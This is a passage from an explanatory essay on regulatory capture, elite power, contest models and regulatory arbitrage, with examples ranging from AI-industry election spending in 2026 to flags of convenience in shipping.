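Congress can also reduce R by changing how it pays the firm. Suppose a project costs an efficient firm $80 million and an inefficient one $100 million, and Congress pays a flat $100 million. An efficient firm that conceals its costs keeps $20 million, so if k is 2, Congress has to offer the agency $10 million for the proof. If Congress instead pays $50 million plus half of the actual costs, an inefficient firm still breaks even, but an efficient one keeps only $10 million, so the necessary reward falls to $5 million. But the firm then keeps only half of every dollar it saves,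 which gives it less reason to cut costs.

In the full model, the firm can lower its costs through effort. Let ψ(e) be the burden of effort e, and d the cost advantage of an efficient firm. Such a firm can match an inefficient one's costs with d less effort, so if the contract leads an inefficient firm to exert effort e,

R(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − d).

Each further saving takes more effort than the last, so R rises with e. Congress therefore responds to the threat of capture by weakening the incentive to cut costs. This leaves the public worse off even if the agency never accepts a favour.

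Laffont and Tirole also find that opposing lobbies don't always offset each other. In their model, consumers want low prices, which Congress is more likely to deliver when it knows the truth, so consumers have no reason to pay the agency to hide information. But local residents who want less pollution share the firm's interest in concealment, because hidden information leads to lower output. A stronger residents' group can therefore end up raising the firm's profit. This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. The model also assumes that Congress itself serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification.

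### Money, careers, information and outlook

The most familiar way to influence a regulator is with money, and much of this spending is legal. A firm can donate to the elected officials who control an agency's budget, or it can help their opponents. If the officials believe the firm's threat to help their opponents, the firm may not have to spend anything.

Officials may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there, a problem known as the revolving door. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017), in *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, studied this problem at the US Patent and Trademark Office by linking examiners' decisions to their later jobs. According to Boult, a firm of patent attorneys, the sample included more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms.

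Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The extra patents were of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them, which suggests that these firms weren't just filing better applications. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that, judging by location, might plausibly have hired them. A later version, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018), adds that the effect was weaker in recessions, as one would expect if examiners respond to the prospect of a job.

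This is good evidence that career hopes influence decisions, but it doesn't show that firms offered jobs as rewards or that the revolving door is equally harmful elsewhere. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that how desirable the revolving door is depends on the agency. A regulator that never hires from industry may not understand what it regulates.

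A regulator can also depend on a firm for information. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017) describes a regulator who passes on a firm's less accurate data because collecting better data costs money. The firm profits from the inaccuracy, though the two exchange no favours. The market's operator would be in this position if it asked the largest sellers how many dispatched parcels go missing and based the new rule on their answer.

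Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect. Regulators who spend their working lives with an industry may come to believe that whatever helps it helps the public. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It looks almost the same as honest persuasion, since officials sometimes agree with an industry because it is right.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They define it as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

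1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately sought the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the older evidence doesn't meet this standard. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only that an interested observer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture occurred. Finding that someone gained from a rule doesn't prove capture either. The economist Roger Noll observed that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

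Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a case in which the evidence did not support a claim of capture. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and many historians blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and a colleague found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers.

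The patent study passes the second test fairly well but not the third, because an examiner might seek a firm's favour without any encouragement. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may cause them to miss some real capture. That is reasonable for a historian or a court, but someone designing a scheme should be more suspicious. The market's operator doesn't need proof that a seller has corrupted its rule-making before closing an obvious way to do so.

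Even proven capture doesn't always justify scrapping the rule. Suppose a rule gives the public $10 million in benefits and costs $4 million to run, and industry influence reduces the benefits by $3 million. The public still gains $3 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and reserve "strong capture" for cases in which the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. They also think industries now try to weaken regulation more often than they use it to keep out rivals, so abolishing a rule that an industry has weakened may give the industry what it wanted.

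### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI is the current test case, because its developers and investors have spent heavily to influence which legislators will regulate them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. It wanted one national framework for AI in place of separate state laws.

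Public First, which favours tighter regulation, launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. The Center campaigns for stricter limits on political money, and its total includes donors who disagree about regulation. The Center says the industry copied cryptocurrency companies, which had built a large fund to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. It also expects the industry to keep spending after the elections, on lobbying.

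The main target was Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York legislator and was running for Congress. Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries went to supporting or opposing him. He lost in June. Such a campaign can also influence hundreds of other candidates, who see it and fear the same treatment. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donates to candidates open to regulation, said he stepped in because of this fear (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October.

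By then the industry's money had become a liability for some candidates. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, which Curi attributes partly to a revolt inside OpenAI. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

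The results were poor for the industry. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped shape key races. The AI super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed elsewhere also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

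White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, and spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. White's fuller review, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), found that the super PACs won every safe race they entered, but most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

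These losses show that money couldn't overcome a hostile electorate, at least in a good year for Democrats, but the money may still have had influence. A donation to a sure winner does little to change the election, but it may help the donor get a meeting afterwards. Legislators who support regulation may also remember the campaign against Bores.

### Advocacy or capture?

Almost all of this spending is evidence for only the third of Carpenter and Moss's tests, that companies and investors deliberately tried to influence policy. To establish capture, a critic would still have to identify a particular rule, explain what would have served the public, and show that the money helped move the rule away from that. The Campaign Legal Center claims that earlier donations to the Trump administration brought the industry clear returns. That could be true, but favourable decisions from an administration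 that already disliked regulation don't prove it.

A company is engaged in ordinary advocacy when it argues publicly against a safety test or funds candidates who promise to repeal it, even if it spends heavily on the campaign. Voters can still reject those candidates, as many just did. Carpenter and Moss likewise think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it in repeated elections than when an agency brings it about.

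Suppose instead that the law requires the test and an agency's own staff find that a company's models fail it. If the head of the agency repeatedly waives the requirement after private meetings with the company, and can't point to any new evidence, that would strongly suggest capture, though a single waiver would be a much weaker sign.

The same standard should apply to groups that favour regulation. Curi reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has long funded AI safety groups, has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. If a regulator adopted rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, a critic could reasonably ask who had drafted them and why, although those ties don't make the groups' arguments wrong.

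### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Stigler's theory suggests that large AI companies might welcome strict safety rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later, more moderate view that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Established drug companies can pay for the trials that American regulators require far more easily than small innovators can. The costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law led many smaller banks to leave the market.

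AI rules could have the same effect. A $2 million safety audit would take 20% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion.

One reply is that the advantage a rule gives large firms isn't enough to show why the rule exists. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to a cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and inferred that they liked how it made entry harder for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or public support could explain the rule's survival just as well.

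The election spending also fits the theory poorly. If large AI companies as a group wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, OpenAI's president and investors would have had little reason to fund the network that Public First was set up to oppose. Anthropic's position fits the theory better, but it also fits a sincere concern about safety. A useful check is whether a company still supports a rule that binds it but exempts its small competitors.

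The cost to small firms is therefore a good reason to design safety rules carefully but a weak reason to reject them all. Regulators could exempt small developers or pay for their audits. A small company might still build a dangerous model, so an exemption should depend on what the model can do as well as on the company's revenue.

### Comparing the safeguards

In the market, a public advocate would directly address the users' failure to organise. If the operator charged each of the million users $1 to fund an advocate, who could pay for the opposing campaign, each user would save $2.50. The advocate has to know the subject and actually represent users, or the money is wasted. Moss and Carpenter also cite the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, who found that consumers and other scattered groups organise far more often than Olson's theory predicts. An operator might therefore get good results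 by supporting an existing users' group.

Independent funding helps mainly by letting an agency pay for its own measurements and experts, so it doesn't have to rely on a firm's. Moss and Carpenter describe research that attributes the relative independence of three American public health agencies partly to their having their own scientific expertise. The source of the money matters too. The operator could pay its rule-makers from a fixed levy on every sale, so that no seller could reduce their budget by complaining.

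Cooling-off periods address capture through officials' careers by restricting what they can do after they leave. The main American law is fairly narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*, such laws focus on stopping former officials from lobbying the people they used to work with, so an official may still be able to work for a regulated firm.

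Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees to study revolving-door restrictions that apply only above a certain salary. They found unusually many employees just below the threshold, which suggests that some give up pay to avoid the restrictions. Congressional staff also clustered below the threshold of a similar rule, and PoliSciData reports that those who stayed below it were more likely to become lobbyists. A restriction based on an official's power over a firm would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

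Estimates from the payroll study suggest that strict rules would drive few staff out of government, although people often object that talented staff would leave. Tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of public employees by only 0.14%, according to a summary of the study published by the business school Drexel LeBow. Removing all restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save firms about $340 million a year in compliance costs. These figures come from a model, and a 0.14% loss could still hurt an agency that depends on a few rare specialists.

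Having several overseers makes every kind of influence more expensive if a firm must persuade all of them. Suppose the dispatch rule needs approval from two independent bodies, and a separate $1 million campaign gives the firm an even chance with each. The firm would now pay $2 million for a one-in-four chance of gaining $3 million, which is a bad bargain. But if either body could relax the rule alone, the firm would need to persuade only the weaker one. Moss and Carpenter also warn, drawing on the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries such as finance, that dividing scarce expertise between agencies can leave each of them more dependent on industry.

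Disclosure takes little effort and makes all the other safeguards easier to enforce, but it works only if somebody pays attention. Moss and Carpenter give the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Congress created it in 1980, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national news coverage of buried chemicals at Love Canal in New York. Journalists had done research that individual voters had little reason to do themselves.

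Donors who expect that kind of attention have a reason to hide. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. A disclosure rule therefore has to require the name of the person or company that first supplied the money, and the enforcer has to penalise anyone who conceals it.

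## Checking who has the power to change the rules

The market's operator could fund an advocate for users, publish every meeting with sellers and bar its staff from working for them, and still lose control of its rules. Those safeguards limit how participants influence the people in charge, but they don't stop a participant strong enough to replace those people or ignore their decisions.

Political economists distinguish between de jure and de facto power. Laws and institutions assign de jure power, such as a vote or an official's authority to issue a permit. De facto power comes from money, force or organisation, regardless of the law. A reform that gives people new legal rights may therefore change little if their opponents have enough de facto power.

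### How an elite makes up for lost legal power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a society with a small elite, such as landowners, and many citizens. The elite profits from rules that hold wages down, while the citizens want employers to compete for workers. The contest for power has three steps, which repeat every period:

1. Members of both groups decide how much to spend on de facto power, for example on bribes, lobbying or hired force.
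2. Chance determines how well the citizens organise. In a democracy, they also have a legal advantage.
3. The group with more total power chooses the economic rules for that period and the political system for the next one.

In equilibrium only the elite spends because, as in Olson's argument about small groups, each of its members has much more at stake.

A one-period version in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, which Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2006, shows what happens when citizens gain the vote. Let S be the elite's total spending, φ the power that each dollar buys, and η the citizens' legal advantage. The elite's net power is φS − η. Each member gains R if the elite wins, and keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected gain:

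φ × f(φS − η) × R = 1.

Here f is the rate at which the elite's chance of winning rises with its net power, φS − η. If democracy raises η and changes nothing else, the equation holds only if net power returns to its old value. The elite therefore spends η/φ more, and its chance of winning stays the same.

Suppose the ten largest owners in the market would each gain $4 million from controlling its rules. If their net power is x, measured in millions of dollars, their chance of control is 1 − e^(−x). If users have no vote, the owners spend until 4e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = 1.39 and a 75% chance of control. The table shows what happens if users then gain a vote that offsets $1 million of net power.

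| Reform | Owners' total spending | Chance that owners control the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.39 million | 75% |
| Users gain the vote | $2.39 million | 75% |
| Vote, and each dollar buys half as much power | $3.39 million | 50% |
| Vote, and control is worth half as much | $1.69 million | 50% |
| Vote and both other changes | $0 | 0% |

The vote alone only makes the owners spend another $1 million. Combining it with limits on the owners' influence and on their gains from control makes the contest not worth entering. These figures assume that each owner expects the others to contribute. In the two cases with a 50% chance, no owner would pay the whole bill alone, so the owners might give up in those cases too.

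The offset is complete only under special assumptions. Acemoglu and Robinson find that it is partial if democracy makes the elite's spending less effective, or if each additional unit of influence takes more effort to gain than the last. In their full model, a somewhat stronger democracy can increase the elite's chance of control, because the elite fights harder to avoid living under it. But if the citizens' legal advantage is large enough, the elite may stop investing in influence and democracy may become permanent.

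Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a society in which it is harder to abolish democracy than to influence its economic policy. Elections can then continue for a long time while the elite usually gets the economic rules it wants, which they call captured democracy. Someone checking a scheme therefore needs to know whether users' votes change any decisions, not just whether users still have a vote.

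### The American South after the Civil War

The American South is Acemoglu and Robinson's main case. Before the Civil War, its cotton economy relied on slavery, and its income per person was about 70% of the national level. The war ended slavery, and freed men gained the vote. During Reconstruction, when the federal government tried to remake the South, Northern troops helped enforce these rights.

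The old Southern political elite kept its land and much of its organisation. It blocked plans to give farmland to freed slaves and regained control, particularly after the last Northern troops left in 1877. Southern states then used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote from Black citizens. Violence and restrictions on movement helped landowners keep wages low. In the 1940s, Southern income per person was still about half the national level.

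Several later changes broke this pattern. Mechanical cotton pickers reduced the value of cheap labour, and many Black workers moved north. The civil rights movement and the federal government limited what local elites could achieve through intimidation. In the model's terms, both R and φ fell, much as in the last row of the table.

Acemoglu and Robinson contrast this with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and came with the abolition of trading monopolies and other privileges. Parliament's opponents lost sources of income as well as legal authority. Two cases can't establish the theory, and they differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests checking how much income and authority a reform leaves its opponents.

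### Indonesia's leftover mayors

Indonesia is a better test because chance gave some local elites longer than others to prepare for democracy. General Soeharto's regime fell unexpectedly in May 1998, but its appointed district mayors were allowed to finish their five-year terms, so a mayor appointed in 1994 would normally leave in 1999 and one appointed in 1997 would stay until 2002. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture* (Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann, 2017) compared 129 districts after all these mayors' terms had ended.

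Each extra year made firms 2.4 percentage points more likely to report paying illegal fees to the military or police, compared with an average of 14%. It also raised the chance that a later mayor or deputy mayor had links to the old regime by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Villages had fewer schools and health services for their population, and fewer candidates ran for mayor. Support for Soeharto's party was higher in these districts in 2004 and 2009, though it hadn't been before Soeharto fell.

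The appointment dates were unrelated to earlier conditions in the districts, so the comparison is fairly convincing. The researchers also found no sign that the central government had punished districts with longer-serving mayors by giving them less money. They think these mayors used their time in office to form alliances with the military, hire loyal officials and buy votes. Other research on Indonesia describes these tactics, but this study doesn't measure them directly.

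The results support the claim that elites invest in de facto power when they are about to lose formal power. They can't show whether this investment fully offset the loss, since every district became a democracy. They also suggest that a long delay before a reform takes effect is dangerous. If the market's operator announces that users will elect its rule-making board in three years, the largest owners can use that time to prepare to influence the result.

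### Promises from people who will be stronger later

A weak participant may sincerely promise to respect the rules, yet have a strong incentive to break that promise after growing stronger. Suppose the operator limits the size of each owner's business, and one owner asks it to lift the limit. Expansion would earn the owner $6 million and the operator $2 million. But once larger, the owner could force through a rule change that earns it another $5 million and costs the operator $4 million.

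The owner promises not to do this. But once the owner has grown, keeping the promise would cost it $5 million, and the operator would be too weak to punish it for breaking its word. The operator foresees this and refuses to lift the limit, so both lose an expansion that would have benefited them. This is a commitment problem, and the owner would be better off if someone could force it to keep its promise.

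The owner could solve this by leaving a bond of more than $5 million with a third party that neither side controls. The owner could also pay the operator more than $2 million in advance to cover the operator's expected loss. That payment would persuade the operator but wouldn't protect users who relied on the old rule.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has the same difficulty, because whoever wins the current contest also chooses the future political system. If citizens win only temporarily, a promise of higher future wages is worth little to them unless they also gain lasting power.

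Leaders face a version of this problem with their own subordinates. Myerson argues that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power, and that the leader must be credibly committed to delivering those rewards. Officials won't believe this promise from a leader who could safely cheat any one of them, so he may gain from giving them the collective power to remove him.

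### Estimating who would win

Economists use contest models to describe how resources affect the chance of winning a lawsuit, an election or a war. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two common versions. In the ratio version, participants who commit resources C₁ against an enforcer's C₂ win with probability

p = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m).

The number m measures how decisive superior resources are. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total resources. Participants with 10 units against an enforcer's 30 then win 25% of the time. If their resources grow tenfold and the enforcer's stay the same, they win 100/130, or about 77%, of the time.

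The second version uses the difference between the two sides' resources:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))),

where k has a similar role to m. The table compares several assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance with 10 against 30 | Chance with 100 against 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 25% | 77% |
| Ratio, m = 2 | 10% | 92% |
| Difference, k = 0.05 | 27% | 97% |
| Ratio, m = 1, enforcer's resources three times as effective | 10% | 53% |

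The last row uses a variation from *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in which one side gets more from the same effort. Legal authority could give an enforcer this advantage, for example by letting it freeze an account that a challenger would have to hack. In that row, the advantage helps the enforcer a great deal but doesn't fully protect it when its opponents grow tenfold.

Growth also raises the penalty that the enforcer needs. Suppose a successful challenge to the rules is worth $3 million and has a 25% chance of success. A $1 million penalty for failure is enough to deter it, because 75% of $1 million equals 25% of $3 million. If the participants grow tenfold, and the value of a successful challenge grows with them, the penalty has to be $10 million, but the market's operator can collect only $100,000 from an owner.

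A group can become dangerous without any of its members becoming more powerful. Ten participants with 10 each have as much in total as one participant with 100 if they act together. The standard contest formulas don't show when this will happen. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives them from a few basic assumptions, most importantly that a contest between two sides depends only on the efforts of those two sides, but in politics the outcome often depends on which side the bystanders join.

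The two versions also differ in whether both sides always fight. In the ratio version they do, because someone who commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all. In the difference version, the weaker side may keep something even if it doesn't resist. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 and wins 93% of the prize, while the second commits nothing.

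An enforcer that cares less about a rule than its opponents do may give in without a visible dispute. So a reviewer shouldn't treat a lack of disputes as evidence that the rules are secure, especially if the enforcer has stopped challenging the strongest participants.

These models are better for comparing situations than for forecasting, because nobody can look up the right value of m for a dispute over a market's rules, and people rarely commit everything they own. But if a scheme is safe only because its participants are small today, the calculation shows how quickly it could become unsafe.

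### When strength replaces property rights

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an extreme form of rule by strength. Nobody has property rights, everyone's strength rank is known, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker person holds. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if no one both wants and is able to take more from someone weaker.

Suppose three people each need one house. The strongest takes her favourite, the next strongest takes his favourite of the remaining two, and the weakest gets the last one. Nobody can get a house they like better by force. The result is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other arrangement makes one person better off without making another worse off.

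Economists often praise competitive markets for being efficient, as the jungle is. Piccione and Rubinstein use the jungle partly to show that efficiency is a weak reason for praise, since an efficient allocation can still rest entirely on coercion. They also show that a market for houses can produce the same allocation as the jungle if the richest buyer is the strongest person, the second richest is the second strongest, and so on.

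The model assumes that people can consume only a limited amount, because otherwise the strongest would take everything. It leaves out the cost of fighting and, in its basic form, alliances among the weak. Someone designing a scheme can use the model as a worst case, in which no one will defend the rules and participants keep only what nobody stronger wants.

Strong people can often gain more by threatening to take things than by taking them. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, study two people who can trade after the stronger one has had a chance to use coercion. The stronger person uses the threat of coercion to get better terms in the trade. Similarly, a dominant owner in the market might get low fees and slow investigations by hinting at what it could do, without ever seizing anything. The written rules would stay the same, and every contract would look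 voluntary.

### Why people obey a law

Even the strongest ruler needs others to carry out orders. A president who wants to imprison a rival needs police officers to make the arrest and guards to lock the door. Each of them may obey mainly because they expect the others to obey and to punish anyone who refuses.

The economists George Mailath, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite concluded that a law works by changing what people expect of one another. It can't change the game they play, because passing it doesn't change what anyone is physically able to do. Kaushik Basu makes the same argument and applies it to officials as well as citizens. A speed limit deters a driver only if police officers choose to fine speeding drivers, and the officers' choice depends on what they expect from their superiors, courts and colleagues.

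For example, suppose the operator bans an owner for fraud and asks ten payment firms to stop serving that owner. Each firm earns $50,000 from the owner. If the others honour the ban, they will refuse to work with any firm that breaks it, which would cost that firm $200,000. Each firm will therefore honour the ban if it expects the others to, and will otherwise keep serving the owner for the $50,000. The same ban on the same firms can succeed or fail depending on what they expect each other to do.

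Both outcomes are equilibria, so something has to lead people to expect one rather than the other. Game theorists call an outcome that stands out a focal point, and focal points are central to Myerson's account of how institutions work. A written law, a court's judgment or a long tradition can make an outcome focal.

The political scientist Barry Weingast applied this reasoning to rulers in 1997. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both resist an abuse, the ruler must back down, but the ruler can abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other.

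Suppose the operator changes a rule to take $2 million from small sellers and offers large sellers $750,000 of it to stay quiet. The change will fail if both groups protest, but protesting would cost each group $500,000. Large sellers would therefore end up $1.25 million worse off by protesting than by staying quiet. They should still protest if they expect the operator to take $2 million from them next year, and expect the small sellers to defend them only if they help now.

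The two groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. If large sellers think the rule change is a reasonable fee and small sellers think it is theft, they won't protest together. Weingast argued that a constitution can solve this problem by stating clear limits, so that citizens know when to resist and expect others to do the same. His main example was also the Glorious Revolution, after which England's political factions agreed on limits on the Crown.

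A constitution is self-enforcing if everyone who could break it expects to do worse by trying. It needs no outside enforcer, but it needs people who will notice a breach and oppose it, even at some loss to themselves. A clear rule helps them, which is a practical reason to write "the operator may not change fees during a contract" instead of "the operator shall treat sellers fairly".

### Whether laws can bind the strong

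The history of Reconstruction suggests that law can change outcomes when it is enforced, rather than merely recording what power has already decided. *Freedom Road Dead End* (2025) compares places with more and less federal enforcement, using the locations of troops and of offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that assisted former slaves. Black people made greater social and economic progress where enforcement was stronger, and the effects lasted until at least the early twentieth century.

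The study suggests a plausible mechanism, in which Black political power raised local property taxes and this led to more schooling. But the gains were smaller in cotton-plantation areas, where landowners benefited more from cheap labour. The government also didn't place its troops at random, so other local differences may explain some of the gap.

Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* argues that the local presence of troops limited how far elites could offset Black citizens' new legal power, even though the occupying force was never large and shrank rapidly. Chacón and Jensen's *Democratization, De Facto Power, and Taxation* (2018) stresses that the army enforced Black suffrage from outside in ten Southern states. The law made a difference while an army enforced it, but the later collapse of those rights shows the danger of relying on an outside enforcer that may leave.

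Laws can also be effective in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In the market example, the ten owners would stop spending altogether if the users' vote offset more than about $29 million, because control would then cost them more than it was worth. Cross-country studies disagree about how much democracy changes economic policy, as one would expect if some reforms reach such a threshold and others don't.

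When laws bind powerful people, they do so by changing what those people can gain, what their helpers will do, or how their opponents coordinate. The helpers may matter most, because someone who needs thousands of helpers to break a law takes a bigger risk than someone who needs five. Machines that could replace those helpers would reduce that risk.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by listing everyone who could amend the rules or ignore them, including people with no official authority to do either. For the market, the list might look like this.

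| Who | How they could amend the rules | How they could ignore them | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Publish new terms | Keep deposits it should return | A court, or sellers who protest together |
| The largest owner | Threaten the operator's income | Refuse to accept a penalty | A bond held by a third party |
| Ten large owners together | Take over the rule-making board | Agree to disregard a ban | Users' votes, or rivalry among the owners |
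| An engineer who controls payments | Change the software | Release money without approval | A second person who must approve each change |

The last column needs the most scrutiny, because each safeguard depends on someone's willingness to act. For every entry, the reviewer should ask:

1. **Who would have to act, and what would it cost them?** A court is little help to a seller who can't afford a lawsuit.
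2. **How much would it cost to overcome the safeguard, and who would gain more than that?** If the ten owners could control the board for $2 million and expect to gain $30 million, the users' votes won't protect them.
3. **Whose help would a rule-breaker need?** An engineer who can release payments alone is a greater danger than one who needs a colleague's approval.
4. **Would everyone recognise the breach?** If not, people who would oppose it together may each wait for someone else to move.
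5. **Would the answer change if a participant grew tenfold?** If it would, the operator should set up the bond, the size limit or the outside court while it is still strong enough to insist.

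## Checking whether participants can move out of reach

An owner who can't change the market's rules may still be able to avoid them by moving an activity, or changing its legal form, so that weaker rules apply. This is called regulatory arbitrage. It often breaks no rules, so inspectors and fines can do little about it.

### Three ways to escape a rule

The most direct way for participants to get out of a rule's reach is to move the activity. For example, a bank can lend through a subsidiary in a country that requires banks to hold less shareholder money against losses.

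A firm can also continue the same business under a different legal form. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes regulatory arbitrage as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. In the market, a seller could take payment for a "reservation" instead of a sale. If the delivery rules cover only sales, the seller can collect the money without filing any delivery report, true or false.

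The last way to move out of reach is to choose who judges disputes. If an owner's terms send every complaint to a distant arbitrator who charges buyers $2,000, few buyers will pursue a $500 claim, even if the rules entitle them to the money.

Given these benefits, Pollman's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) asks why companies don't use regulatory arbitrage more. She cites Victor Fleischer's earlier work, which lists legal, professional, ethical and political limits, as well as the cost of setting up the arrangements. For example, a lawyer may refuse to approve an obviously artificial deal, and politicians may close a loophole once it becomes notorious.

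### When a participant will stay

An owner who can move stays in a strict market if

A ≥ C.

A is the extra yearly value of access to the strict market compared with a laxer one, before subtracting the cost of the rules. C is the yearly cost of complying, including the lost profit from any breaches the owner has to give up. An owner who gives up twelve false reports a year, each worth $10,000, stays only if access to the strict market is worth at least $120,000 a year more than access to the laxer one.

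Suppose honest trade earns this owner $400,000 a year in the strict market and $300,000 in the lax one. Moving would cost the owner only $100,000 a year in honest income, so the owner leaves. If moving also had a one-time cost of $500,000, equivalent to $25,000 a year at 5% interest, the total would rise to $125,000 a year and the owner would stay.

Better enforcement makes leaving more attractive. At 5% detection, a false report still earns $5,000 on average, so an owner who stays and cheats twelve times makes $60,000 a year. The lax market offers only $60,000 more. If the operator raises detection to 10%, cheating in the strict market earns nothing on average, and the lax market's advantage doubles to $120,000. The operator should therefore expect some owners to leave when it improves its inspections, and it shouldn't assume that those who leave have stopped cheating.

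An owner may also leave after a breach but before the operator has proved it. The operator can prevent this by keeping each deposit until it has finished checking the owner's last deliveries. It is harder to stop an owner from returning under a new name.

### Ships that choose their flag

Shipping is a clear example of regulatory arbitrage, because a ship can change its legal nationality without changing its route. A ship follows the laws of its flag state, the country that registers it. Some countries run open registers, which accept ships with foreign owners, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience".

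According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*, open registers' share of world tonnage rose from 5% in 1950 to 72% in 2021. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, reports in *Maritime and other transport* (2026) that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together registered about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan.

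The savings can be very large. The U.S. Maritime Administration's *Comparison of U.S. and Foreign-Flag Operating Costs* (2011) put the average cost of running an American-flag ship in foreign trade at $20,053 a day in 2010, compared with $7,454 for a foreign-flag ship, a difference of about $4.6 million a year. These costs exclude fuel, port charges and the purchase of the ship. The American figures are unaudited, and the agency's job includes promoting the American fleet, but the gap is too wide for modest errors to explain.

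Crew costs account for almost nine tenths of it. American-flag ships must hire American citizens, while owners under other flags can often recruit wherever wages are lowest. For American owners, then, the main attraction of a foreign flag was cheaper labour. But the agency also listed the absence of government safety inspections among the typical advantages of an open register.

Some owners kept the American flag, and their reasons fit the staying condition. An owner who agreed to make a ship available to the military in an emergency could receive about $8,500 a day from the government, which covered two thirds of the average cost gap. The ships could also carry government-reserved cargo at rates well above commercial ones. About 110 American-flag ships were in foreign trade at the end of 2010, and 60 of them were in the payment programme. More than 540 American-owned ships sailed under other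 flags.

### What port inspections changed

A ship that escapes its owner's national laws still has to load and unload at a port. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of visiting foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). A port can require repairs and detain the ship until the owner makes them (Paris MoU press release, 2026). Canada and most of Europe's coastal countries now belong to the agreement.

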